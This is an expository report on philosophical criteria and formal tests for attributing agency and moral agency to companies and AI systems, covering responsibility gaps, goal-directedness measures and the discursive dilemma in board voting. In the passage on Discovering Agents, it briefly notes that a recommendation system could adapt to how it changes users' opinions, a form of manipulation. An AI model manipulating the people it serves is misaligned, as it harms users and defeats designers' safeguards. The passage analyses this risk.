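# Criteria and tests for attributing moral agency to groups and AI systems

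## What it means to call something a moral agent

A moral agent is an entity that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard case. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else qualifies, including AI systems and organised groups such as companies and states. The disagreement matters in practice because when a company or an AI system does harm, somebody has to decide whether the fault lies with particular people or whether the company or system can itself be at fault.

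The passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel in 1987, and almost two hundred people died. List (2021) discusses the case in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but after long legal proceedings, no one was held responsible to an extent that seemed to fit the deaths. The proceedings focused on finding guilty individuals, while much of the failure lay in how the company as a whole ran its ships. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when nobody is fully responsible for a harm that a person would have been responsible for, had a person done it. List expects AI to create such gaps too. A self-driving car may injure somebody even though its developers, owners and operators all took proper care.

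Blaming the company or the car would close the responsibility gap, but wanting to close it is not evidence that either one is a moral agent. As List points out, a hurricane does not become responsible for enormous damage just because people bear little responsibility for it. Mistakenly attributing moral agency also does harm. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that goes unnoticed because people have attributed moral agency to the wrong kind of thing. If a benefits office blames its software for wrongful refusals and the public accepts the excuse, the officials who chose the software escape scrutiny.

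### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is a system that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. List's example is a person who goes to the kitchen because they want tea and believe there is some there. Many things besides people seem to fit this definition. Behavioural ecologists ascribe goals to animals, and economists model firms as rational actors. A group agent is an organised collective that is itself an agent, over and above its members. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because treating the crowd as having aims of its own explains nothing further about them.

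Some theories of agency are broad enough to include bacteria and simple learning programs. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency requires a more sophisticated capacity for intentional action, meaning behaviour caused in the right way by beliefs, desires and intentions. Whether any AI system has such states is disputed, so calling a system an "agent" does not establish that it can act intentionally.

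Something can be an agent without being a moral agent. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* counts both dogs and people as natural agents, meaning agents produced by biological processes, but ties moral agency to the further idea of accountability. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it is a moral agent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes responsibilities to moral agents and rights to moral patients, because harm to patients matters.

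An infant, a dog and a company each seem to have some of these statuses but not others. Anyone who neglects a newborn wrongs it, but the newborn has no duties and does very little that counts as action. A toddler is plainly an agent but, Semler argues, not a moral agent, because toddlers lack moral concepts such as wrongness. A dog has goals and beliefs of a sort, and cruelty wrongs it. Its owner can train it to stay off the sofa or shut it out of the room, but cannot give it a moral reason to stay off, and the dog cannot justify climbing up. List counts well-organised companies as agents and thinks that some are moral agents too, since they have ethics committees and compliance departments through which they judge what is permissible. It is much less clear that anyone can wrong a company itself, as distinct from its staff and shareholders. A company's legal rights to own property and to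 sue do not settle the point, because legal personhood is different from moral status.

The example of the company also casts doubt on an assumption most writers seem to make, that all moral agents are moral patients. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), follows the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders in setting out five ways the two classes could relate: they could be identical, share no members, or overlap in part; all patients could be agents; or all agents could be patients. Semler finds no obvious reason to rule out an agent that is not a patient. The common view would follow if the capacity to feel were necessary and sufficient for being a moral patient, and also necessary for being a moral agent, but each of those premises needs an argument.

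The capacity to feel raises the question of consciousness, a word with two technical senses. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as feeling the pain of a burn. Sentience, in its narrower sense, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A state is access conscious if its content is available to other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary duplicate of a human being with no inner experience, has only access consciousness. It pulls its hand off a hot stove and screams but feels no pain. Semler takes access consciousness to be clearly necessary for moral agency but argues that phenomenal consciousness is not necessary.

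Writers also disagree about whether moral patients must be conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites several recent writers who think an AI system might be a moral patient without being conscious, including Ladak, who thinks sufficiently complex preferences and goals might be enough. The definitions of agent and patient should therefore leave out consciousness unless there is a good argument for including it.

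### What "moral agency" has meant

Semler counts eight distinct notions of "moral agent" in the literature. Semler's survey begins with Haksar, for whom moral agents are those whom we expect "to meet the demands of morality". Haksar adds that they are accountable, have duties, and are open to praise and blame, but does not settle whether a moral agent needs all of these features. Watson defines moral agents as those who can, to a significant extent, act effectively in moral matters. Watson also calls them autonomous and answerable to others, but it is unclear whether these features help to make an agent competent or are part of what moral agency is. Arpaly does not define the term. Her subject is moral worth, meaning how much praise or blame a particular agent deserves for a particular act, so readers have to infer which capacities an agent would need.

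How well something does in moral matters is a separate question from whether it can be blamed. A hospital program might rank emergency patients just as a conscientious doctor would, but nobody thinks of demanding an apology from it when it errs. A corrupt judge does badly in moral matters and is fully open to blame. Semler's thesis also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for those acts, so "it did wrong" and "it is to blame" may need different criteria.

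The term "moral agent" becomes more ambiguous when applied to machines. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that some authors borrow "agent" from software engineering, and for them an "artificial moral agent" raises no question of responsibility or rights. Others change the concept so that machines fit it. Floridi and Sanders, for example, require only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which a computer system can have when described at a suitable level of abstraction. Most authors keep the traditional concept and ask whether a machine could satisfy it. Behdadi and Munthe reviewed this debate and judged it "conceptually confused". They would stop searching for the conditions of moral agency and instead ask how far to include artificial entities in human practices that normally presuppose moral agency.

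*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* takes a similarly practical line. It argues that if moral agents are those whom society should hold to account, and the purpose of holding them to account is to maintain or improve society, then only humans should be called moral agents. One difficulty is that companies respond to some of the same pressures as people. Regulators can go after a company's assets or its permission to operate, and often do so to maintain or improve society. Semler makes a more general objection. A community must be consistent in deciding whom to admit, and it admits humans because of their capacities, so excluding something else with the same capacities would be arbitrary. This seems right, but it leaves open practical questions about institutions, since a city may have excellent reasons to keep a human official answerable for a decision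 whatever the software can do.

This report uses Semler's working definition, which stays close to the traditional concept. A moral agent is a genuine source of moral action, meaning an entity that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. As an example of the first condition, two manufacturers might recall the same faulty heater, one because its board judged that customers should not have to run the risk of fire, and the other because its lawyers found a recall cheaper than the lawsuits. Only the first would be acting for a moral reason, but a record of the recalls would not show which company that was.

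### Causing a harm, answering for it and being responsible for it

The second half of the definition depends on the word "responsible", which has several ordinary meanings. Pettit distinguishes causing a harm, being accountable for it, and being responsible for it in the full sense. Suppose a dog runs into the road and knocks over a cyclist. The dog caused the injury. If the law makes owners pay for such accidents regardless of fault, the owner is accountable. She has to answer for the harm and compensate the cyclist, even if she had locked the gate and a stranger opened it. She is responsible in the full sense, the one that makes blame appropriate, only if the accident reflects on her own conduct, for instance because she knew the latch was broken and didn't fix it.

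List's proposals for AI rely on the distinction between accountability and responsibility. Under a strict-liability regime, the owner or operator of an AI system would pay for any harm it did, even if no one proved negligence or intention. Victims would be compensated without anyone having to settle whether the system is a moral agent, though the payment would not show that anyone deserved blame.

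Pettit sets separate conditions for full responsibility, which concern the choice an agent faces, the judgment it can make about that choice, and its control over what it does. List uses the term "moral agency" slightly differently from Semler, reserving it for the capacity to make normative judgments and respond to them, and treats knowledge and control as separate requirements for responsibility. The two usages are compatible if one reads "can be morally responsible" as a standing capacity. A woman whose captors have kept crucial facts from her remains a moral agent, though she may not be responsible for a choice she made without knowing them.

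### Criteria and tests

A criterion is a condition that something must meet to count as a moral agent, and a test is a procedure that yields evidence on whether it meets that condition. Semler's thesis illustrates the difference with an imaginary extraterrestrial called TJ, who lands on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people, and whose inner workings scientists cannot yet explain. Philosophers must work out which capacities moral agency requires, then find out whether TJ has them and whether their verdict should change if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. Having two eyes would be a bad criterion because eyes are irrelevant to moral agency, and being human would be a bad one because it excludes TJ without a reason. Semler asks that every criterion be testable in principle, but allows that some capacities have no adequate test yet.

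Some theorists treat a test for agency as a criterion for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system is an agent if people can usefully predict its behaviour, over a wide range, by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. List accepts this success as good evidence of agency but denies that agency consists in it. On List's view, a system could be predictable in this way and still lack the states that make something an agent, whereas on Dennett's there is no hidden fact about agency that such sustained success could miss.

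Several terms from the study of measurement help in judging a test, and a written driving exam illustrates them. The exam is reliable if the same learner gets about the same mark on two versions of it. It has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is the ability to drive safely rather than memory of the handbook. Even a perfectly reliable exam may measure only memory. A false positive is a learner who passes but cannot drive safely, and a false negative is one who could drive safely but fails, perhaps because she reads slowly.

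How much to trust a pass on a driving exam also depends on how many of the learners taking it can drive safely. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 learners can, and that the exam passes 90 per cent of those who can and 10 per cent of those who cannot. Then 90 safe drivers and 90 unsafe ones pass, so half of the passes are wrong. Similarly, if moral agents are rare among the systems researchers test, even a fairly good test will produce many false positives.

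A learner driver can pass a written test by memorising the handbook without being able to drive. A similar problem is acute for language models, AI systems that developers train to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Their training text includes a great deal of human moral argument, so a model may give the expected answer to a moral question without having the capacity the question was meant to detect. An examiner can compare a learner's written answers with their driving, but nobody has a comparable check for moral agency outside the human case. Adult humans are the only widely accepted example of moral agents, and Semler warns against deriving the criteria directly from them, because a feature that suffices in people may not be necessary elsewhere, and moral emotions may accompany moral agency in people without being part of it.

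These definitions suggest an order for the questions. The first is whether there is an agent at all, because a thing that does not act cannot act for moral reasons. When many people or programs work together, the next question is whether the agent exists at the level of the members or the whole. Only then does it make sense to ask whether that agent meets the moral conditions, and how anyone could measure this.

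## Tests for whether a system is an agent at all

List calls anything an "intentional agent" if it meets the three conditions in the definition of an agent, which are that it has representations, has goals, and acts on both. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) illustrates the idea with a small robot that rolls about among upright cylinders on a table-top, scanning. When a cylinder falls over, the robot goes to it and sets it upright again. Its movements vary with where the cylinder fell, but they all lead to the same result.

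List's conditions for intentional agency are minimal. They don't require the emotions, hopes and fears that adult humans have, or the ability to reason about what one ought to do. But it is hard to find out whether something has even simple states such as goals. Someone who opened the robot's casing would see only wires, and a company has no body to inspect, so most tests of agency start from behaviour.

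### Predicting behaviour from goals

Dennett's test doesn't require examining a system's internal workings. An observer takes the intentional stance towards a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, working out what something with those beliefs and goals would do, and seeing whether the system does it. Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system. People can better predict a volcano or the solar system from physical laws, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance, and an alarm clock from what its makers designed it to do, which he calls taking the design stance.

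List compares Dennett's test with the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner, and a machine does well if the judge cannot tell its replies from a person's. A version for self-driving cars might check whether a car behaves in heavy traffic as a human driver's car would. List expects the two tests to mostly agree, because a system that people can successfully interpret as an agent should do well in a suitable imitation game, and vice versa.

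Dennett's test and the imitation game can give different results. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will take an undefended queen and will usually win, but it may play so well that a judge can tell it is a machine. A program that replays recorded human remarks might fool a judge for a minute without pursuing any goal. The Moral Turing Test, which applies the imitation game to moral questions, has the same weakness. Dennett's test seems better for identifying agents because it depends on whether goals explain what a system does, and the system doesn't have to resemble a person.

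### When explanations need an agent

List argues from two premises that saying a company wants higher profits is more than a manner of speaking. The first is that nobody can make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them. The second is that if explaining an entity's behaviour requires ascribing some property to it, that provisionally justifies thinking it really has that property. It follows that we are provisionally justified in thinking that these collectives really are agents.

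The second premise comes from the general view that we should decide what exists by consulting the best available science. For example, we have a reason to believe in gravity because physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without it. Similarly, economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, with the models of rational choice they use for individuals. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. The argument doesn't cover every case of people acting together. Workers on strike share an aim and produce a joint effect, but List attributes the agency to the individual workers.

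List's argument gives no reason to think a thermostat is an agent, because a single rule about when the switch closes predicts everything it does. One can also predict its behavior correctly from the intentional stance, by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is at 18, and so turns on the heating. On a thin reading, the thermostat even seems to meet List's three conditions, with the sensor as its belief and the dial as its desire. But the rule makes these ascriptions dispensable. List says that some of the weaker AI systems are perhaps best viewed as advanced tools.

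This reply makes the verdict depend on what else people know. Someone who had never seen inside a thermostat might struggle to explain its behavior without saying that it wants and believes things. The same problem is larger with language models. People may find they need to describe a model as trying to finish a task only because nobody can yet trace how it produces its output. List's conclusion is provisional, so it can be revised, but this also means that the argument is weakest where the inner workings are least understood.

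The second premise also has a problem. Engineers explain waves by treating water as a continuous fluid, and could hardly do otherwise, but nobody infers that water has no molecules. List would say that we have a special reason to doubt the literal reading here, since chemistry gives a better account of what water is. For companies, the argument depends on whether a better account also exists. If the incentives of managers and shareholders explained everything a company does, the company's own goals would be a convenient idealisation. If those incentives leave something unexplained, List's argument holds.

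### Agency at a level of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the choice of which of its features to observe. At a given level, an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an external prompt, and adaptable if its interactions can alter the rules by which its state changes.

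If a program learns to play noughts and crosses, someone who watches only its games sees it lose, change how it plays and start to win, so at that level the program is adaptable. A programmer who can also read the learning algorithm sees one fixed rule that turns past results into the next move, so at that level the program is not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders accept that adaptability depends on the level, but they don't think this makes agency arbitrary, because the purpose of an inquiry determines which level is appropriate.

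They also count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no beliefs, intentions or feelings. Their definition can be this broad because they separate accountability from responsibility. An accountable agent, in their sense, is the source of a morally significant action, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Only a responsible agent deserves praise or blame. Their example is a rescue dog, which does good by finding a buried person but treats the search as a game. (Pettit uses "accountable" differently, for someone such as a dog's owner who has to answer for a harm.) Because the two notions are separate, an investigator can identify a piece of software as the source of a harm without first deciding whether it has a mind or finding a human who is to blame.

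Critics object that this approach tests for something other than moral agency. In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are moral entities, because people design them for purposes and they affect others, but not moral agents, because they form no intentions of their own. Other critics hold that accountability in the ordinary sense presupposes consciousness. Floridi and Sanders had anticipated such objections. They argue that observers lack the privileged access needed to test for inner mental states, and that if only responsible beings count as moral agents, harms with an artificial source are left out of moral discussion.

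The reply is a fair point about what investigators can observe, but it doesn't show that a source of harm can act for moral reasons, which is what people want to know when they ask whether to blame it. The conditions work better as a test of agency in general, and one of them, adaptability, reappears in the formal tests.

### Changing what the actions achieve

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet this definition. Someone could say that the rock wants to stop the water and never make a wrong prediction,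 but the paper observes that the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and choosing left 30 per cent. The experimenter then changes one feature of the world and gives the mouse repeated trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten, the odds reverse and the mouse should switch to left. It should also switch if the cheese is still on the right nine times in ten but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four.

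A further step separates goals from means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was a means. The mouse still responds to changes in how it can get the cheese, even when getting the cheese leads to nothing else, so the procedure identifies the cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that an agent chooses optimally after each change. The proof therefore doesn't cover an animal or company that adapts slowly or badly.

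The thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts, but the policy it produces generally does not once it is frozen. A language model's parameters are usually frozen too, but a model can sometimes change its choice when a user tells it that an action now has different effects. By this definition, a model that did so reliably would have a better claim than the thermostat to be an agent by itself.

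Drawing the boundary differently can change a judgment about safety. Some researchers proposed that recommendation systems maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that the systems would not manipulate users. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a model from past data on users. If people reacted to content differently, the data would be different, which would change the model and therefore the recommendations. The system could therefore be adapting to how it changes people's opinions, even though the original diagram showed no incentive to do so.

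Nobody can rerun a company's history with different consequences for its actions, though a new tax or fine sometimes approximates this. The test is much easier to apply to software, because an experimenter can change the environment at will.

### Scoring how far a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure compares a prediction that assumes the system is pursuing a particular goal with a uniform guess, which gives every available action the same probability.

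A goal by itself doesn't fix a prediction, because a system may pursue it well or badly. The method therefore uses a family of goal-based models, one for each level of success the system could have. Each model is as random as it can be while still reaching its level of success, which keeps out any further assumption about how the system works. For a single choice, the models give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × U). U is how well the action can be expected to serve the goal, and β is how strongly the system favours actions that serve it. When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is very large the system almost always takes the best action. The score belongs to the model that fits best:

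score = max over β of E[log pβ(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here pβ is the probability the model assigns to an action, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. With several choices in a row, the terms for each choice are summed.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. The best goal-based model gives a probability of 0.9 to the move towards the cheese and 0.1 to the other, so its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. A uniform guess averages ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). MacDermott and colleagues' own example uses a mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.19. A mouse that always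 gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

The score measures evidence for the goal-based model over the uniform guess. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 18 out of 20 independent trials, that record is nearly 1,600 times as probable under the goal-based model as under the uniform guess. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it, because β can be negative and avoidance is as predictable as pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign, though their measure doesn't.

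They tested the measure on simulated policies in a small grid world, where the task is to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for the stated goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the policy is aiming for that goal. When they searched for the goal that best fitted the policy, the score stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described it better.

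The score reflects what a system does in the conditions in which it is observed, so a system can score highly by accident. A mouse that can only turn right, in a house where the cheese is always on the right, gets the full 0.69, even though it would keep turning right if the cheese moved. The experiment in *Discovering Agents* would reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest that interventions of that kind might separate true goals from goals that merely fit the observed behaviour.

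A second limitation, which matters more for language models, is that the result depends heavily on which outcomes the tester considers. If the set of possible goals is rich enough, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Scoring a language model against the text it writes would therefore reveal little, so the tester has to pick outcomes in the world beyond the text. If the tester overlooks the outcome the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The method also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough.

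### Looking at the mechanism

Behaviour can mislead because very different mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) give the example of an excellent poker player who loses because of bad cards, so the result doesn't show the player's ability. They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they transform the information they receive. Class I systems have no memory and map input directly to output, as a simple reflex does. Class II systems can also draw on past inputs through internal states, but always combine the information in the same way. In Class III systems, the system's own past activity changes how it combines the information.

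Kagan and colleagues argue that genuine agency arises only in Class III. They treat this condition as necessary but not sufficient, so the test can rule systems out but cannot show that a system is an agent. Their caution is justified, because a system's past can affect its responses without the system trying to do anything. A paperclip, for example, stiffens as someone bends it back and forth, which changes how it responds to the next bend. It lacks the feature that *Discovering Agents* looks for, which is behaviour that changes depending on what that behaviour would achieve.

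The classes are also harder to apply than they look. The paper lists on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, though both names describe a device that switches fully on or fully off. This inconsistency doesn't affect the result for thermostats, since neither class would make them agents, but it would matter for a language model. The model's frozen parameters suggest Class II, but the text of a conversation changes how it handles the next message, and someone might count that as a change in the processing itself. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system. Yet their own classes seem to require a decision about where the input stops and the system begins, which is much like the kind of choice Floridi and Sanders include in their definition.

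### Goals and moral reasons

Good results on all of these tests would not show that a system acts for moral reasons. Suppose a drug company cuts the price of a medicine and more patients can afford it. An experiment in the style of *Discovering Agents* could in principle show whether the company treated the patients' health only as a means to profit. The experiment would need a situation in which their health no longer affected profit, to test whether the company still responded to it. If the company did, that would be good evidence that patients' health was one of its goals.

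A sheepdog may protect lambs as an end in itself, but nobody thinks it has judged that lambs ought to be protected. The formal tests cannot detect such a judgment. The measure of goal-directedness, for example, treats a goal as a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. Those numbers could be the same for a nurse who believes she owes her patients good care and for a program built to keep survival rates up.

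## Telling a group's judgment from its members' judgments

Companies issue statements that look like moral judgments. A board may vote that the company ought to fit a safety guard to a machine, record the vote in its minutes and pay for the guard. This could be the company's own judgment, or "the company judged" could be shorthand for what the directors think. Finding out which requires explaining how individuals' acts can amount to acts of the company, and then looking for cases in which the company's judgment differs from its members'.

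### Decision structures

The philosopher Peter French gave an early answer in a 1979 paper, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, and developed it in a 1984 book. He argued that every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is the organisation chart, which shows who holds which position and who answers to whom. The other is a set of recognition rules for telling which decisions are the company's. Some rules are procedural. For example, a committee's decision may count as the company's only once the level above has ratified it. Others concern policy and require a decision to fit the company's basic commitments.

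Suppose a safety manager signs an order for a machine guard. If she has the authority to sign, and the purchase carries out the board's policy on injuries, the order is an act of the company, done for the company's reasons. If she uses the same form to order a sofa for her own flat, the act is only hers. French's account fits the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that someone is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under some description. One event can have several descriptions, so the manager may have signed to please her boss, while the company bought the guard to prevent injuries.

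Critics object that companies often don't make decisions the way their organisation charts and rules prescribe. A tester could instead look at how people actually decide, but would then have to judge which of their habits count as rules. Critics also doubt French's sharp division between organised bodies, which can be moral persons, and collections of people, which cannot. A street gang with a leader and a few customs seems to fall in between.

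French's structures also don't establish that a group has its own judgment when all its members agree. If all the directors think the company ought to buy the guard, the rules turn their shared opinion into an official decision, but there may be no judgment besides theirs. Cases in which the directors disagree are harder.

### Three directors and a safeguard

Suppose three directors must decide whether to install a safeguard on a dangerous machine. They agree that the company ought to install it if and only if the danger is serious and the safeguard would work. Each director holds a consistent set of views.

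| | The danger is serious | The safeguard would work | We ought to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board takes a majority vote on each question, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. No director holds that combination of views, and a director who did would be irrational. This happens because different majorities support the two premises. A and B think the danger is serious, and A and C think the safeguard would work, but only A thinks both.

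Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts, where several judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it before deciding whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons from several connected judgments. In one of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise. Every premise therefore has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers oppose giving up the pay rise.

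A group can run into the dilemma even when it votes on issues at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes bear on the answer, whatever most members now prefer.

The dilemma need not be common. Each director can combine views on the two premises in four ways, so a board of three has 64 possible combinations. Only six produce the dilemma, one for each way of distributing the views of A, B and C among three people. But a dependable procedure must also work in those six cases.

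### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that no procedure for turning members' judgments into group judgments, majority voting included, can meet all of a short list of conditions. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members whose agenda includes two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. On the directors' agenda, "we ought to install it" serves as the claim that both premises are true.

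Some of the conditions apply to the procedure. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of views that members might hold, as long as each member's own views are rational. Anonymity requires it to ignore who holds which views, so the result would be the same if A and B swapped all their views. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on which members accept that proposition, and to do so in the same way for every proposition. A board that decided some questions by majority and others by unanimity would violate systematicity.

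The group's judgments must also be as rational as the theorem assumes each member's to be. For every proposition on the agenda, the group must accept either the proposition or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it already accepts (deductive closure).

The directors' views are enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. Two directors accept that the danger is serious, two accept that the safeguard would work, and two accept that the company ought not to install it. Under anonymity and systematicity, propositions with equally many supporters get the same treatment, so the board must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the first two entail that the company ought to install the safeguard, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that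 the company ought to install the safeguard. But this entails that the danger is serious, which the board has not accepted. The procedure cannot avoid the contradiction by refusing to handle these views, because universal domain requires it to handle them. For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add pairs of members with opposite views, and for even-numbered groups they use a tie between a proposition and its negation. The proof does not require the members to be people, so it also applies to three computer programs that vote.

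A group that wants rational judgments must therefore give up one of the conditions on the procedure or accept gaps in its judgments. Discussion might prevent the problematic combinations of views by bringing members closer to agreement. Majority voting produces rational judgments for an odd number of members if they can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. The group's judgments then match those of the person in the middle. A group can also give up anonymity by letting a chair decide.

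If the group gives up completeness, it can accept only propositions that a very large majority supports. With three propositions to decide, the majority has to be more than two thirds, which means unanimity on a board of three. A, B and C do not all agree on any proposition, so their board would reach no judgment. List and Pettit also consider giving up consistency or deductive closure, but think the resulting judgments would be too irrational to guide action.

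### A judgment that most members reject

The remaining option is to give up systematicity. Under a premise-based rule, the directors vote only on the premises, and the board accepts whatever follows. A, B and C would then commit the company to installing the safeguard, even though B and C think it ought not to. In the electrocution example, the same rule would make the workers give up a pay rise that all three of them would vote to keep. The rule therefore fails to respect unanimous views, which is a requirement in some of the later theorems that *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) discusses.

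A premise-based rule is still worth adopting because it gives a group reasons for its decisions. Suppose the board votes only on the conclusion and rejects the safeguard, and an injured worker asks why. B voted against it because he thought it wouldn't work, and C because he thought the danger wasn't serious, but a majority of directors disagrees with each of these reasons, so the board has no reason of its own to offer. List and Pettit note that groups often need reasons because they have to answer to their own members and to outsiders. This matters for moral agency because acting for a moral reason requires some connection between the reason and the act.

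The example proves that a group's judgment on a question can differ from that of most or even all of its members. It refutes the simplest individualist account, on which "the board thinks so" means that most directors think so. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held a view of this kind. Quinton thought that people speak metaphorically when they ascribe attitudes to groups. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. List allows that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too loosely organised to be an agent, but thinks he is wrong about companies.

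The example does not prove that the board has a mind of its own. Anyone who knows the rule and the directors' votes on the premises can work out the verdict. A spreadsheet given the six votes could also display "install" without judging that anyone ought to do anything. The board's verdict is more plausibly a judgment if the company buys the safeguard because of it, reconsiders when tests show that the safeguard fails, and applies the same standard to the next machine. The discursive dilemma doesn't show whether any company does these things.

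### Aggregative properties and group cognition

Another approach is to ask whether a property of the group is just the sum of what its members contribute. Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity* (1997), calls such a property aggregative and sets four conditions for it. The mass of a heap of stones meets all four. Swapping two stones, or replacing one with another of the same mass, doesn't change the heap's mass. Adding or removing stones changes only how much mass there is. Dividing the heap into smaller heaps and recombining them makes no difference. And each stone contributes its own mass regardless of the others. Wimsatt calls properties that aren't aggregative emergent, because they depend on how the parts are organised.

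Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, apply Wimsatt's idea to groups of people. They examine particular capacities, such as memory and problem solving, rather than the general question of what makes something cognitive. In one task, people linked in a network each choose a colour, and the group succeeds when no two neighbours have the same one. Some network shapes make this easier than others, and groups found solutions faster when people could see only their immediate neighbours. If the group's ability just reflected its members' abilities, we would expect more information to help. Theiner and colleagues conclude that groups have cognitive capacities that depend on how they are organised and exceed the sum of their members' capacities.

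The directors' verdict under the premise-based rule is not aggregative by Wimsatt's conditions. If two more directors join who agree with B about everything, three out of five will think the safeguard wouldn't work, and the verdict will change to "do not install". The effect of each vote also depends on the other votes. If A stops thinking the danger is serious, the verdict changes, but it would not change if C thought the danger was serious too.

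Dividing a group into subgroups can also change the result. Suppose four members of a nine-person board accept a premise and five reject it. A majority vote of the full board rejects the premise. But if the board splits into three subcommittees of three, and two of these each contain two supporters, majority votes in two of the three subcommittees accept it.

Swapping members makes no difference when every vote counts equally, but many organisations assign different questions to different members. Suppose the board asks C alone to judge whether the danger is serious and B alone to judge whether the safeguard would work. Both say no, so the board rejects the safeguard. If B and C exchange tasks, both say yes and the board installs it, although nobody has changed their mind.

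So the verdict depends on how the board is organised. But a test that required nothing more would produce many false positives, because an ordinary majority vote on a single question also breaks several of the conditions, and few people would call every show of hands group cognition. In a later paper, Wimsatt treats failures of aggregativity as a way to detect organisation, and suggests that truly aggregative properties are mostly conserved physical quantities. Wimsatt also thinks that a property can be emergent even if the parts and their arrangement fully explain it.

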